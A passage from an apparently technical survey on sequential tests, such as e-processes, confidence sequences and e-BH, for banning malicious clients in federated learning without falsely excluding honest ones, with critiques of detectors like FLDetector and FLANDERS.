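With $q = 0.01$ and equal penalty and reward steps ($k = 1$), the client misses 1% of rounds. If the penalty step is ten times the reward step ($k = 10$), it misses 10%. Once $q$ exceeds $1/(k+1)$, which is about 9% for $k = 10$, the penalty grows without limit and the client is effectively banned, even if the server has no formal ban.

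Flag rates of that size are plausible. As with MANDERA's K-means, the server forms two clusters even without an attack, so some honest clients may land in the smaller one. Honest clients also form the smaller cluster whenever malicious clients are the majority of a round, which is why Syros and colleagues added the penalty. For a population with 40% malicious clients and 20 clients per round, they estimate a malicious majority in about a third of rounds. That estimate is too high because they use a bound in the wrong direction. The binomial distribution they assume gives 13%.

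An honest client in this example has about a 9% chance of being in the minority each round, and it will be penalized at that rate even if the clusters separate honest from malicious clients perfectly. With $k = 1$, the honest client misses about 10% of rounds, while a malicious client is flagged in about two thirds of its rounds and its penalty keeps growing. With $k = 10$, the honest client misses 97% of rounds. The same mechanism can work well or exclude nearly everyone, depending on two settings that the server chooses.

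Decay makes formal bans much safer for clients that the server rarely flags. With $p = r = 1$ and a ban at a penalty of 3, a client flagged 1% of the time has about a 0.05% chance of a ban in 500 rounds, compared with 88% under a three-strike rule whose strikes never expire. Even with decay, a client flagged 20% of the time has a 98% chance of a ban. Decay gives no protection to clients like the five in FedMAST's experiments, whose updates the server rejected 69% of the time.

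Such exclusions would be hard to detect from accuracy. Without an attack, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 87.33% with DROPlet, a lighter version of the defence that keeps the clustering and the penalty, and 87.56% with no defence.

### What a published per-round rate implies

The August 2026 paper *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* gives enough detail to turn its attack-free rejection rate of 2.5% into a lifetime rate. Each of the 12 clients in that synthetic test represented a vendor of vehicle devices. With 67% participation over 80 rounds, an average client faced about 54 tests. If these were independent and every client had the same rate,

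$$L = 1 - 0.975^{54} \approx 0.74 .$$

A server that banned vendors at their first rejection would lose about nine of the 12 without any attack. If it banned them at their third rejection, it would lose about two. If it only discarded the rejected updates, each vendor would lose between one and two updates on average, which is a minor loss.

The 74% figure depends heavily on the independence assumption. The experiment had about 643 updates, so a per-round rejection rate of 2.5% means 16 rejections, however they were distributed among the 12 vendors. If all 16 hit one vendor, that vendor lost 30% of its updates and the other 11 lost none, for an average lifetime rate of 8%. If every vendor had at least one, the lifetime rate was 100%.

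The tests are probably not independent across rounds, because the server compares each update with the same client's earlier accepted ones. According to the paper, a genuine change in a vendor's data, such as a simulated heatwave that alters temperatures and voltages, can also delay that vendor's contributions. A heatwave lasts for more than one round, so rejections would tend to come in runs.

Persistent differences between clients matter even if each client's own tests are independent. The table shows the expected number of bans among 100 honest clients over 500 tests, for three populations with the same average false-rejection rate of 1% per round.

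| Per-round rates of the 100 clients | Banned at first rejection | Banned at third rejection |
|---|---|---|
| all at 1% | 99 | 88 |
| 90 at 0.2%, 10 at 8.2% | 67 | 17 |
| 95 at 0%, 5 at 20% | 5 | 5 |

The simple formula, applied to an average rate, overstates how many honest clients the server will ban. It also hides that the server is almost certain to ban the clients with the highest rates, who typically have unusual data. Strikes help greatly when rejections happen by chance, as in the top row at 100 tests or the middle row at 500, but they make no difference in the bottom row.

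### How many clean runs a small rate requires

To measure a lifetime rate directly, researchers need many complete training runs with only honest clients. If the lifetime rate is $L$, the probability of seeing no false ban of a given client in $n$ independent runs is $(1-L)^n$. If they see none, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence that $L$ is below a given limit, provided that this probability is at most 5% when $L$ equals the limit. That takes 59 runs without a false ban for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Estimating a rate near 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 runs.

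Published experiments are much smaller. Each DRSGD-ByMI result on images comes from five runs. Even if no false ban occurred in any of them, the result would be compatible with a lifetime false-ban rate of 45%. Counting the 100 clients in each run as separate observations would overstate the evidence, because the clients share a model, a reference and often a partition of the data.

Researchers can save some computing by recording the scores from runs in which the server rejects nobody. Until the first rejection, training proceeds as it would with the test switched on, so one set of runs shows how often any threshold would have produced at least one false rejection. The same runs can also be used to set the threshold. If the server rejects only scores above the highest score in 19 clean runs, the chance of any false rejection in a twentieth run is at most 5%, provided all 20 runs are statistically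 alike. This limit covers every client and every round, however their scores depend on one another. However, the threshold may be too high to catch many harmful updates, and the 5% limit is not guaranteed for a deployment with different hospitals or a longer schedule.

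## Sequential tests that remain valid over many rounds

A server that judges each client after every round needs an error limit that covers all rounds together. Statisticians have built tests with such limits since the 1940s, and four kinds are useful here. They differ mainly in what the server must know in advance: how malicious clients behave, how long training will last, or only how often it flags honest clients by mistake.

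Suppose the server flags a client whenever its score exceeds a threshold, and an honest client has at most a 1% chance of being flagged in each round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. All 100 clients take part in every round, and the operator accepts a 5% chance of ever banning an honest one. By Bonferroni's argument, it is then enough to keep each honest client's chance of ever being banned to at most 0.05/100 = 0.0005.

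### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald's test weighs two exact descriptions of a client against each other. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an observation $x$ if the client is honest, and $q(x)$ its probability if the client is malicious. After $t$ rounds the server computes

$$\Lambda_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{q(x_i)}{p(x_i)} .$$

Wald's sequential probability ratio test tracks $\Lambda_t$, the likelihood of the client's updates through round $t$ under a model of malicious clients divided by their likelihood under a model of honest ones. The test bans the client once $\Lambda_t \ge (1-\beta)/\alpha$, accepts it as honest once $\Lambda_t \le \beta/(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise waits for another round. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the intended rates of false bans and missed detections. The actual rate of false bans is at most $\alpha/(1-\beta)$. If the rounds are independent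 and both models are correct, no test with the same two error rates needs fewer rounds on average.

Suppose a malicious client is flagged in 10% of rounds. Each flag then multiplies $\Lambda_t$ by 0.1/0.01 = 10, and each round without one multiplies it by 0.9/0.99 ≈ 0.909. With $\alpha = 0.0005$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the two limits are 1,800 and 0.1.

The lower limit is a bad idea in federated learning. After 25 rounds without a flag, $\Lambda_t$ falls below 0.1 and the server never tests the client again, so an attacker who avoids being flagged for 25 rounds can then send malicious updates untested. The server can drop the lower limit and keep testing. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace this open-ended kind of test to Darling and Robbins in the 1960s.

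### A budget for a planned number of looks

Medical trials usually have a fixed maximum length and a handful of interim analyses. For such trials, statisticians set limits on the running total $Z$, the standardised sum of scores, so that the chance of crossing any of them is 5% in all. With $K$ equally spaced looks, the limits at look $k$ are

$$|Z_k| \ge c_P \ \text{ (Pocock)}, \qquad |Z_k| \ge c_B\sqrt{K/k} \ \text{ (O'Brien-Fleming)} .$$

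Pocock's limit stays the same throughout. O'Brien and Fleming's starts very high and ends close to the ordinary 1.96.

Lan and DeMets generalised this in 1983 by treating the error rate as a budget. The operator chooses a function that says how much of $\alpha$ the test may have spent by the time a share $s$ of the planned data is in, and derives each limit from the amount newly released. Two common choices are

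$$\alpha \ln\!\big(1 + (e-1)s\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 - 2\,\Phi\!\big(z_{\alpha/2}/\sqrt{s}\,\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for $\alpha = 5\%$. They imitate Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's limits respectively. For 500 rounds and five looks:

| Round | Pocock limit | O'Brien-Fleming limit | Budget spent, Pocock type | Budget spent, O'Brien-Fleming type |
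|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 1.5% | 0.001% |
| 200 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 300 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 400 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 500 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 5% | 5% |

If a malicious client's scores average a quarter of a standard deviation above the honest mean, its total averages 2.5 at round 100. The server has a 54% chance of catching the client at that look under Pocock's limit and a 2% chance under O'Brien and Fleming's. Pocock's limit is therefore better for stopping attacks early.

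The server can use these limits only if the length of the run and the joint distribution of the totals are known. In practice, this means the scores must be independent and normal, with known mean and variance. With Lan and DeMets' method, the server may add or move looks, as long as their timing doesn't depend on earlier results.

When the server counts flags instead of using normal scores, it can divide the allowed probability of a false ban directly among the looks. If it divides 0.0005 equally among five looks, it bans a client that has at least 7 flags by round 100, 10 by round 200, 12 by round 300, 14 by round 400 or 16 by round 500. At the first look, the server catches 88% of clients with a 10% flag rate. However, even a client that attacks openly from the start stays until round 100.

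### E-processes and Ville's inequality

An e-process lets the server look after every round without a planned end. It is a running score $E_t \ge 0$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[E_\tau] \le 1 \quad\text{for every stopping time } \tau$$

whenever the client is honest. A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only what has happened so far. Ramdas and colleagues explain the definition as a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the client's honesty at fair or unfavourable odds. If the client is honest, no strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence that it isn't.

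The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is an e-process. In the example, the expected factor per round for an honest client with a 1% flag rate is

$$0.01 \times 10 + 0.99 \times 0.909 = 1,$$

and with a lower flag rate it is below 1. The server needs to know only that the flag rate of honest clients is at most 1% given the past. The 10% figure for malicious clients affects how fast it catches them but not how often it bans honest ones.

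Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance that an honest client's evidence ever reaches a level $b$:

$$P\big(E_t \ge b \text{ for some } t\big) \le \frac1b .$$

To prove the bound, let $T$ be the first round with $E_t \ge b$, and let the server stop at $T$ or at round $N$, whichever comes first. This is a stopping time, so the expected value of $E_t$ when the server stops is at most 1. That value is at least $b$ if $T \le N$ and at least 0 otherwise, so $b\,P(T \le N) \le 1$. As $N$ grows, $P(T \le N)$ rises to the probability that $E_t$ ever reaches $b$, so that probability is at most $1/b$.

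For a lifetime limit of 0.0005, the server bans a client when its evidence reaches 2,000. This means a client is banned if it collects 4 flags within its first 20 rounds, 5 within 46, 6 within 71 or 7 within 96, and each further flag extends the window by about 25 rounds. Old flags lose weight slowly.

The time to a ban depends on how fast the logarithm of the evidence grows. For a client with a flag in half its rounds, it grows by

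$$0.5\ln 10 + 0.5\ln 0.909 \approx 1.10$$

per round. Since $\ln 2000 \approx 7.6$, the server bans the client after about 7 rounds. With a 10% flag rate the growth is 0.144 per round, and the ban comes after about 53. Both figures are slightly optimistic, because the evidence can reach 2,000 only at a flag and usually overshoots it. The exact averages are 8 rounds and just under 60.

A plain limit on the number of strikes does much worse. To keep the false ban rate at 0.0005 over 500 rounds, the server would have to wait for 15 strikes, which takes 30 rounds for the first client and 150 for the second.

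Calibration also requires fewer clean scores. If the server sets its flag threshold at the highest of 299 independent clean scores, the flag rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. The earlier method ran a fresh test at a level of 0.0001 in every round to keep the lifetime rate at 5% over 500 tests, and would need about 30,000 clean scores for the same confidence.

### Where the unused error goes

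Ville's inequality gives an upper limit, and the actual rate of false bans can be much lower. De la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for the difference exactly. They consider supermartingales, e-processes whose expected next value never exceeds the current one, and show that for every horizon $N$

$$1 = b\,P(T \le N) + V + D + R .$$

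$V$ is the expected overshoot, or how far the evidence exceeds $b$ when it crosses. $D$ is the expected loss before crossing from bets that were worse than fair. $R$ is the expected evidence left at round $N$ on the paths that never crossed.

In the example, an honest client with a flag rate of exactly 1% has $D = 0$, and $R$ tends to zero because the client's evidence shrinks over time, leaving only the overshoot. When the server bans such a client, the evidence averages about 4,200, so the lifetime false ban rate is about 1/4,200 ≈ 0.00024 instead of 0.0005. Ramdas and colleagues call the inequality "quite tight" in practice and overshoot a second-order effect, but this understates the overshoot when one flag multiplies the evidence by ten.

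An operator who can calculate the crossing probability can lower the limit. Here, a limit of 1,000 gives a lifetime rate just under 0.0005, and the server bans the client with a 10% flag rate about five rounds sooner. De la Peña and colleagues show how to check such a limit for any number of rounds with one finite calculation, since the chance of crossing after round $N$ is at most $R/b$.

### Choosing the factors

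The factors 10 and 0.909 suit malicious clients with a 10% flag rate. With one honest distribution and one malicious one, the likelihood ratio makes the expected logarithm of the evidence grow fastest. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) extends this result to sets of honest distributions. If the assumed malicious distribution is wrong, the evidence may not grow at all. When a client's flag rate is below 4%, the logarithm of its evidence falls on average, so the test usually never rejects an attacker with a 3% rate.

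The server can hedge by averaging. An average of e-processes is again an e-process, however strongly they depend on one another, because expectations add. The server can run one likelihood ratio for every flag rate above 1% and average them with equal weights. The table gives approximate rounds until a ban at 2,000, ignoring overshoot:

| Client's flag rate | Factors 10 and 0.909 | Average over all rates above 1% |
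|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 5 |
| 10% | 53 | 70 |
| 3% | usually never | 900 |

A long clean record also delays a later ban. After 400 clean rounds, the evidence against a client is so low that the server needs 41 rounds to ban it instead of 7 if it starts to collect flags in half its rounds. Averaging shortens this delay too. If the server starts a new e-process every 50 rounds, ten in all over a run of 500, and averages them, it bans the client within about 9 to 13 rounds of the change. An e-process that has not yet started counts as 1 in the average.

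### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence estimates how unusual a client is instead of only testing whether it is honest. It is a sequence of intervals $C_t$ for a quantity $\theta$, such as the client's average score, with

$$P(\theta \in C_t \text{ for all } t) \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

An ordinary 95% confidence interval gives this assurance only for one planned look. The server can build the sequence from e-processes, as Ramdas and colleagues describe, by running one for each possible value of $\theta$ and keeping the values whose e-process is still below $1/\alpha$.

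For independent normal scores with variance 1, a standard choice gives the interval

$$\bar x_t \pm \frac1t\sqrt{(t+1)\,\ln\frac{t+1}{\alpha^2}} ,$$

where $\bar x_t$ is the client's average score. It belongs to a family that Howard, Ramdas and colleagues studied in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2021), which also covers scores that are not normal. For $\alpha = 0.05$ the half-width is 0.33 after 100 rounds and 0.16 after 500, against 0.20 and 0.09 for ordinary intervals. On the scale of the running total $Z_t$, the server replaces the fixed limit of 1.96 with one that is 3.3 at round 100 and 3.5 at round 500. Because the limit keeps growing, an honest client may never cross it.

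If the variance is unknown but the scores lie between 0 and 1, the server can use the method that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas proposed in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2024). For each candidate mean $m$, the evidence is

$$K_t(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1 + \lambda_i (x_i - m)\big),$$

where the server chooses the stake $\lambda_i$ from earlier rounds and keeps every factor nonnegative. If the true mean given the past is $m$, each factor has expectation 1, whatever the shape of the distribution. The factors 10 and 0.909 are a special case, with $x_i = 1$ for a flag and 0 otherwise, $m = 0.01$ and $\lambda_i \approx 9.09$.

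Suppose a client has collected 10 flags in 100 rounds and its flag rate is constant. With $\alpha = 0.0005$ and equal weights on all possible rates, the confidence sequence puts that rate between 1.6% and 28%. The lower end is above 1%, so the server may ban the client, but the width of the interval means the client's rate is still very uncertain after 100 rounds.

### From one client to a hundred

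The limit of 2,000 uses Bonferroni's correction, which is strict when many clients are malicious. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to this kind of evidence. Their version, e-BH, takes one e-value per client, which is a nonnegative number with expectation at most 1 if the client is honest. An e-process stopped at any stopping time provides one. The server sorts the $K$ e-values from largest to smallest, finds

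$$k^* = \max\left\{k : E_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}\right\},$$

and bans the $k^*$ clients with the most evidence. With 100 clients and $\alpha = 0.05$, it bans a single client at 2,000, two clients if both have reached 1,000, and twenty if all have reached 100.

According to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), dependence between p-values can raise the FDR of the ordinary procedure by a factor of up to about $\ln K$. E-BH keeps its guarantee under any dependence, and the reason is short. If the server bans $R$ clients, each of them has $E_k \ge K/(\alpha R)$. Hence, for every client,

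$$\frac{\mathbf 1\{k \text{ banned}\}}{\max(R,1)} \le \frac{\alpha E_k}{K} .$$

*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) singles out this step. Summing over the $K_0$ honest clients and taking expectations gives an FDR of at most $\alpha K_0/K$, the bound in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022). The argument uses each client's expectation separately, so it holds under any dependence between the clients' evidence.

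As with the ordinary procedure, conspicuous attackers raise the risk to honest clients. Once there is overwhelming evidence against 20 malicious clients, the threshold for the next client falls to 2,000/21 ≈ 95. The probability that an honest client ever reaches that threshold can be up to about 1%, roughly 21 times the original bound.

A permanent ban stays in place even if the evidence against the client later falls. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that a procedure should use the highest value each e-process has reached, so that more data never reverses a rejection. They show that e-BH loses its guarantee when used this way, and in their counterexample with two dependent hypotheses, the error rate is about 8% above its limit.

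A server can avoid this if it stops collecting evidence on a client when it bans them. The client's e-value then stays fixed, and the number of banned clients can only grow, so the client continues to satisfy the e-BH condition. The server cannot validly use old peaks of clients that it hasn't banned. If one client's e-value peaked at 1,500 in round 50 and has since fallen to 100, the server cannot combine that peak with another client's e-value of 1,000 in round 80 to ban both.

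To use old peaks, the server must first shrink them with an adjuster, a function such as $\sqrt{x} - 1$. To reach 2,000 after this adjustment, the raw evidence must reach about 4 million. In the running example, that takes 105 rounds instead of 53 for a client with a 10% flag rate. Tavyrikov and colleagues also tried a better adjuster, $(x - 1 - \ln x)/\ln^2 x$, which reduces this to about 88 rounds. In their simulation with 200 hypotheses, e-BH on unadjusted peaks still stayed below its error limit, while both adjusters noticeably reduced power.

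### Why the evidence must allow for everyone's past

E-BH combines the evidence on all clients at a time that may depend on every client's data. Evidence that is valid given one client's own history may be invalid at such a time. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) illustrates this with two streams of fair coin tosses.

In their example, the evidence that the first coin is unfair is multiplied by 1.5 on heads and by 0.5 on tails. Taken alone, this is a valid e-process. But the second stream always shows the first coin's next toss, so someone who watches both streams can stop after one toss if the next is tails and continue to the second if it is heads. The evidence at the stopping point is then 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average is 1.25, which exceeds the limit of 1 for an e-value.

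Clients in federated learning are linked in a similar way, because each one starts a round from a model that depends on everyone's earlier updates. Suppose an honest client has a 10% chance of being flagged just after an attacker distorts the model and almost no chance otherwise. Its flag rate might still average 1% over the whole run. But the rounds with the higher chance can be predicted from the other clients' last updates, so the 1% limit does not hold conditional on all clients' past updates.

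Wang and colleagues give a condition under which the problem disappears. Each round has some shared context, and given that context, the new observations must not depend on anything earlier. The context may be random or chosen in response to past results, and the observations within a round may depend on one another in any way. In federated training, the natural context is the global model the server has just sent out. A flag rate of at most 1% would be enough if it held for every model the server might send, whatever the earlier history, but not if it held only on average over models. The condition needs checking in asynchronous training, where one client's update may reveal something about another's before the server receives the second update.

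If the condition fails, an adjuster makes the evidence valid again but slows the test, as just described. Bonferroni's limit holds without an adjuster. Ville's inequality covers every round of a client's e-process, so a ban at 2,000 has a false rejection rate of at most 0.0005, whatever information the server has about the other clients. Without an adjuster, the FDR of e-BH could rise by a factor of up to 5.2 for 100 clients, as it can for the ordinary procedure under arbitrary dependence. Bonferroni is therefore the safer choice for a consortium that can't verify the condition.

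### Streams of new tests

Phones that take part only once leave no history to accumulate. The server faces an endless stream of new hypotheses, one for each update. Online FDR methods such as alpha-investing, LORD and SAFFRON set the level of each test from the results of earlier ones. One version of LORD tests the $t$-th hypothesis at

$$\alpha_t = w_0\gamma_t + (\alpha - w_0)\,\gamma_{t-\tau_1} + \alpha\sum_{j \ge 2}\gamma_{t-\tau_j},$$

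where $\tau_j$ is the time of the $j$-th rejection, only earlier rejections count, $w_0 < \alpha$ is the initial budget and the positive weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ add up to 1. The server spends its budget gradually and earns some back with every rejection. If the p-values of honest updates are independent of one another and of those of malicious updates, the FDR among all tests so far is at most $\alpha$ at any fixed time. Attackers who react to earlier results break this independence, and the FDR can then exceed $\alpha$. If the honest p-values are still valid given the past, the method limits only $E[V]/E[\max(R,1)]$, where $V$ of the $R$ rejections are false. This is a ratio of two averages, whereas the FDR is the average of a ratio.

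When there is no attack, the FDR limit also keeps the chance of even one false rejection in the whole run at or below $\alpha$, but this requires extremely strict tests. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $w_0 = 0.025$ and weights proportional to $1/t^2$, the thousandth test has a level of about $1.5\times10^{-8}$ if no earlier test has rejected, and no one can calibrate gradient scores that finely. Right after the first rejection, the level jumps to 0.015, so honest clients tested just after a ban face the greatest risk of false rejection. Fischer and Ramdas (2025) note in *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* that most online FDR guarantees hold only at fixed times, so the operator cannot use the test results to decide when to stop without losing those guarantees.

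SeqE-Guard gives a lower bound on the number of false null hypotheses that stays valid at all times. The server multiplies the e-values as they arrive. Whenever the product reaches $1/\alpha$, the server raises the bound by one and removes the largest e-value from the product. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and e-values of 5, 4, 0.8, 0.5 and 14, the product reaches 20 at the second client, so the bound rises to one and the server removes the 5. The remaining four e-values multiply to 22.4, which raises the bound to two. The server can then conclude with 95% confidence that at least two of the five clients are malicious, but it can't tell which ones, and e-BH would ban none of them based on the same e-values.

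*Anytime-valid simultaneous lower confidence bounds for the true discovery proportion* (Preusse, 2025) provides similar bounds for a fixed set of hypotheses, which suits a consortium of hospitals. The method averages the e-processes, so it works under any dependence. If three of 100 clients have evidence of 1,000, 500 and 500, the average is at least 20, which gives a lower bound of one malicious client even if e-BH bans nobody. A server could use such a bound to correct a robust aggregation rule whose assumed number of malicious clients $f$ is too low. But it gives no upper limit on the number of malicious clients, so it can't show that a high $f$ is unnecessary.

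### What continuous monitoring costs

Testing every round slows the detection of moderate attacks. Suppose the operator instead tests each client once, after 36 rounds, and bans those with at least 4 flags. This keeps the false ban rate below 0.0005 and catches a client with a 10% flag rate 49% of the time. The e-process with a limit of 2,000 needs 48 rounds to have a 50% chance of catching such a client. But it bans the client with a 50% flag rate after about 8 rounds, while under the single test that client can do damage for 36. Continuous monitoring is worth the slower detection of moderate attacks if open attacks are a serious possibility.

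For normally distributed scores, the delay is longer when the deviation is small. If a client's scores average a quarter of a standard deviation above the honest mean, its expected running total passes 1.96 after 62 rounds but passes the confidence sequence's limit only after about 180, and an attacker can exploit the extra rounds.

### A false null hypothesis

All these tests correct for repeated looks, but not for a wrong assumption about honest clients. If the true flag rate is 2% instead of the assumed 1%, an honest client's lifetime chance of a ban rises from 0.024% to more than 1%. With 100 independent clients, the chance of at least one false ban is then about 70%, compared with an intended limit of 5%.

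Honest clients with unusual data fare much worse. A hospital with a 20% flag rate reaches 2,000 after about 20 rounds. The five clients that FedMAST rejected in 69% of their appearances would collect their fourth flag after about six appearances. These clients' flag rates really are above 1%, and more rounds strengthen the evidence for that, but it isn't evidence of malice.

Flags that come in runs cause the same failure even if the average rate is correct. If a heatwave or a faulty sensor leads to four flags in a row at the start of training, the evidence jumps to 10,000 and the server bans the client. The 1% limit must therefore hold in each round whatever happened in earlier rounds, including when the previous round produced a flag.

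E-values tolerate some errors that would invalidate p-values. Wang and Ramdas point out that an e-value needs only a bounded expectation, whereas a p-value depends on the whole distribution of the score, including its far tail. This helps with gradients, whose tails are hard to model, but not if the expectation itself is wrong.

### Few federated systems use these tests

Federated defences that ban clients based on an e-process or a confidence sequence are very hard to find. CS-Gate, which uses a confidence sequence to gate client updates, comes close. Zhang and colleagues' method permanently removes clients after a single test, so its error bound doesn't have to cover repeated testing.

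*Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, August 2026) applies anytime-valid bounds to the error rate of a federated system's answers, rather than to the screening of client updates. Each client holds answers that a language model wrote from retrieved documents, and it sends the server noisy counts of its scores and errors. The server tries to certify that the error rate among accepted answers is below a target. It may check after every round and stop at any time.

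The bounds held in every trial, with 500 trials for each main setting, but they were wide. With 20 score thresholds, the bound's allowance for sampling error is about 0.081 after 1,000 records. Hoeffding's inequality would give 0.061 for one planned look at the same quantities. The server never certified the main target of a 10% error rate. It certified a 20% target on one of two benchmarks, in all 200 trials without privacy noise.

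In addition to a valid sequential test, a server that bans clients would need a score whose flag rate for honest clients stays below a known limit in every round, given the current model and all earlier rounds. Few published detectors come with such a limit.

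## Detectors that use a client's history

Several federated detectors use a client's updates from earlier rounds, but few rely on anything like an e-process. Some have no error guarantee, others control the average time until a false alarm, and a few limit false bans over the whole run.

### FLDetector and FLANDERS

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, compare each client with its own past. If a client computes one gradient on all its data in every round, that gradient changes only because the global model has moved. The server can therefore predict it. From the last $N$ global models and combined updates, it estimates a matrix $\hat H_t$ that describes how gradients change as the model moves, and uses the same matrix for every client:

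$$\hat g_{k,t} = g_{k,t-1} + \hat H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the model has one parameter, which has just moved by −0.1, and $\hat H_t = 2$. An honest client that sent 0.50 in the last round should now send about 0.30. If it sends 0.31, the error is 0.01. A malicious client with the same data flips the sign of its gradient, so it sent −0.50 in the last round and now sends −0.31. Its predicted value is −0.70, so its error is 0.39.

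In each round the server divides each client's error by the sum of all clients' errors. A client's score is the average of these shares over the last $N = 10$ rounds. The server stores each client's previous update and last ten shares, plus the shared history of the global model. A hospital with unusual patients can get a low score, because the server compares its update with its own previous one. A hospital with little data and noisy gradients gets a high score even after averaging, because its share of the error is large in every round.

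The server sets the threshold with the gap statistic, which measures how much the spread within clusters shrinks when the scores are split in two. Splitting evenly spread scores shrinks the sum of squared distances about fourfold. The server flags clients only if the sum for the real scores shrinks by more than that, plus a margin for sampling error. For a large normal sample, the sum shrinks by a factor of only 2.75, so the server usually flags no one when honest clients form a single cluster, whereas MANDERA's K-means always rejects someone. The threshold depends on how many clients stand out together. To be flagged among 100 clients, a group of 28 must lie about four standard deviations from the rest, but a single client must lie about 17 away.

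From round 50 onwards, the server repeats this test in every round until it flags a client. It then removes the whole suspicious cluster and restarts training, so one false alarm permanently excludes honest clients. No theorem bounds how often this happens. The paper's theorem shows only that an honest client's expected score is lower than a malicious client's, and it assumes identically distributed data, a small learning rate and attackers who flip the signs of their updates in every round.

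All the measured false rejection rates come from runs in which 28% of clients were malicious. When the server combined updates with Krum, the trimmed mean or the median, it rejected no honest clients in 31 of 36 combinations of attack, dataset and aggregation rule, and at most 15% in the others. With plain averaging, it rejected none in only two of 12 combinations and as many as 22% in the others, or about 16 of 72 honest clients. In that worst case, the server also missed about three of the 28 attackers, and the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time.

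FLANDERS extends the idea of prediction to all clients at once. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, arrange the clients' models in a matrix $\Theta_t$ with one column per client and forecast it as

$$\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B .$$

The matrix $A$ mixes parameters and $B$ mixes clients. A client's score is the distance between its model and its column of the forecast. For a client with no recent history, the server uses the distance from the current global model. The server keeps the $k$ updates with the lowest scores and discards the rest for that round. It replaces the discarded models before fitting the next forecast, so that one bad model does not make the same client's next model look normal.

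To save computation, the server samples 500 parameters and stores only their recent values for each client. With 100 clients, $A$ and $B$ then have 260,000 entries, but the server fits them to only 100,000 numbers, from two rounds of changes. Many choices of $A$ and $B$ fit those changes equally well but give different forecasts, so there is little reason to expect every honest client's next model to lie close to the server's forecast.

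FLANDERS can't guarantee a limit on false rejections because it discards a fixed quota of updates. In a later version, *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues report perfect detection in most tests, with up to 80% of clients malicious. In every test, precision (the share of discarded updates that were malicious) equals recall (the share of malicious updates that were discarded), so the server must have discarded exactly as many updates as there were attackers. An operator who doesn't know the number of attackers can't reproduce this result. A server that keeps only 20 of 100 updates in case 80% of clients are malicious will discard 80 honest updates when nobody attacks.

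The forecast also failed against one attack with 20% malicious clients. On MNIST, precision fell to 0.13, slightly worse than discarding updates at random, so about 17 of every 20 discarded updates were honest. In another test, five of the 20 clients were malicious. They knew which parameters the server had sampled and sent values close to the forecast. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 25% with plain averaging but 10% with FLANDERS added, because the filter kept the predictable malicious updates and discarded honest ones.

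The same paper tested FLDetector and found precision no better than chance: 0.18 to 0.22 with 20% malicious clients, and about 0.80 with 80%. These results are weak evidence about persistent attackers, because the experiment redrew the malicious clients in every round, so FLDetector's ten-round average mostly reflected what a client did before it turned malicious. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that this averaging works well when the attackers stay the same. Precision and recall were equal here too, so the server seems to have rejected a fixed number of clients instead of using the gap statistic.

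### Longer memories and multiplied scores

*Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes MUD-HoG, which keeps two summaries of each client. The average of the client's last $l$ updates smooths out the noise of single rounds, and the sum of all its updates shows the overall direction in which the client has moved the model. The server stores $l + 1$ vectors per client, however long training lasts. With $l = 3$ and ten million parameters of four bytes each, that is 160 megabytes per client.

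The server first looks for flipped signs by measuring the angle between each short average and the median. It then clusters the remaining short averages to find clients that add noise, and uses the long sums to find clients that flip labels. MUD-HoG also has a category for "unreliable" clients, which are honest but have poor data, such as blurry photographs. The server reduces their weight instead of excluding them, so a mistake about them does less harm. The cluster boundaries still have no stated error rate, and the design assumes that malicious clients attack in every round.

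*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) uses clustering in a similar way. It converts each update into a string of letters, which removes small fluctuations, and clusters the clients by the similarity of their strings. If more than one cluster appears, the server forms two groups and flags the smaller one.

A server can extend such a detector to use a client's history by multiplying the client's scores over the rounds. The product resembles an e-process, but it limits false rejections only if the server rejects when the product is large and each factor, given the past, has an expected value of at most 1 for an honest client. Raw similarities are not calibrated this way. Suppose the server multiplies similarities between 0 and 1 and rejects a client when the product falls below 0.5. It will reject an honest client that scores 0.95 every round in round 14. Every client's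 product keeps shrinking, so in a long enough run the server rejects all clients whose similarities stay below 0.95.

### Control charts and average run length

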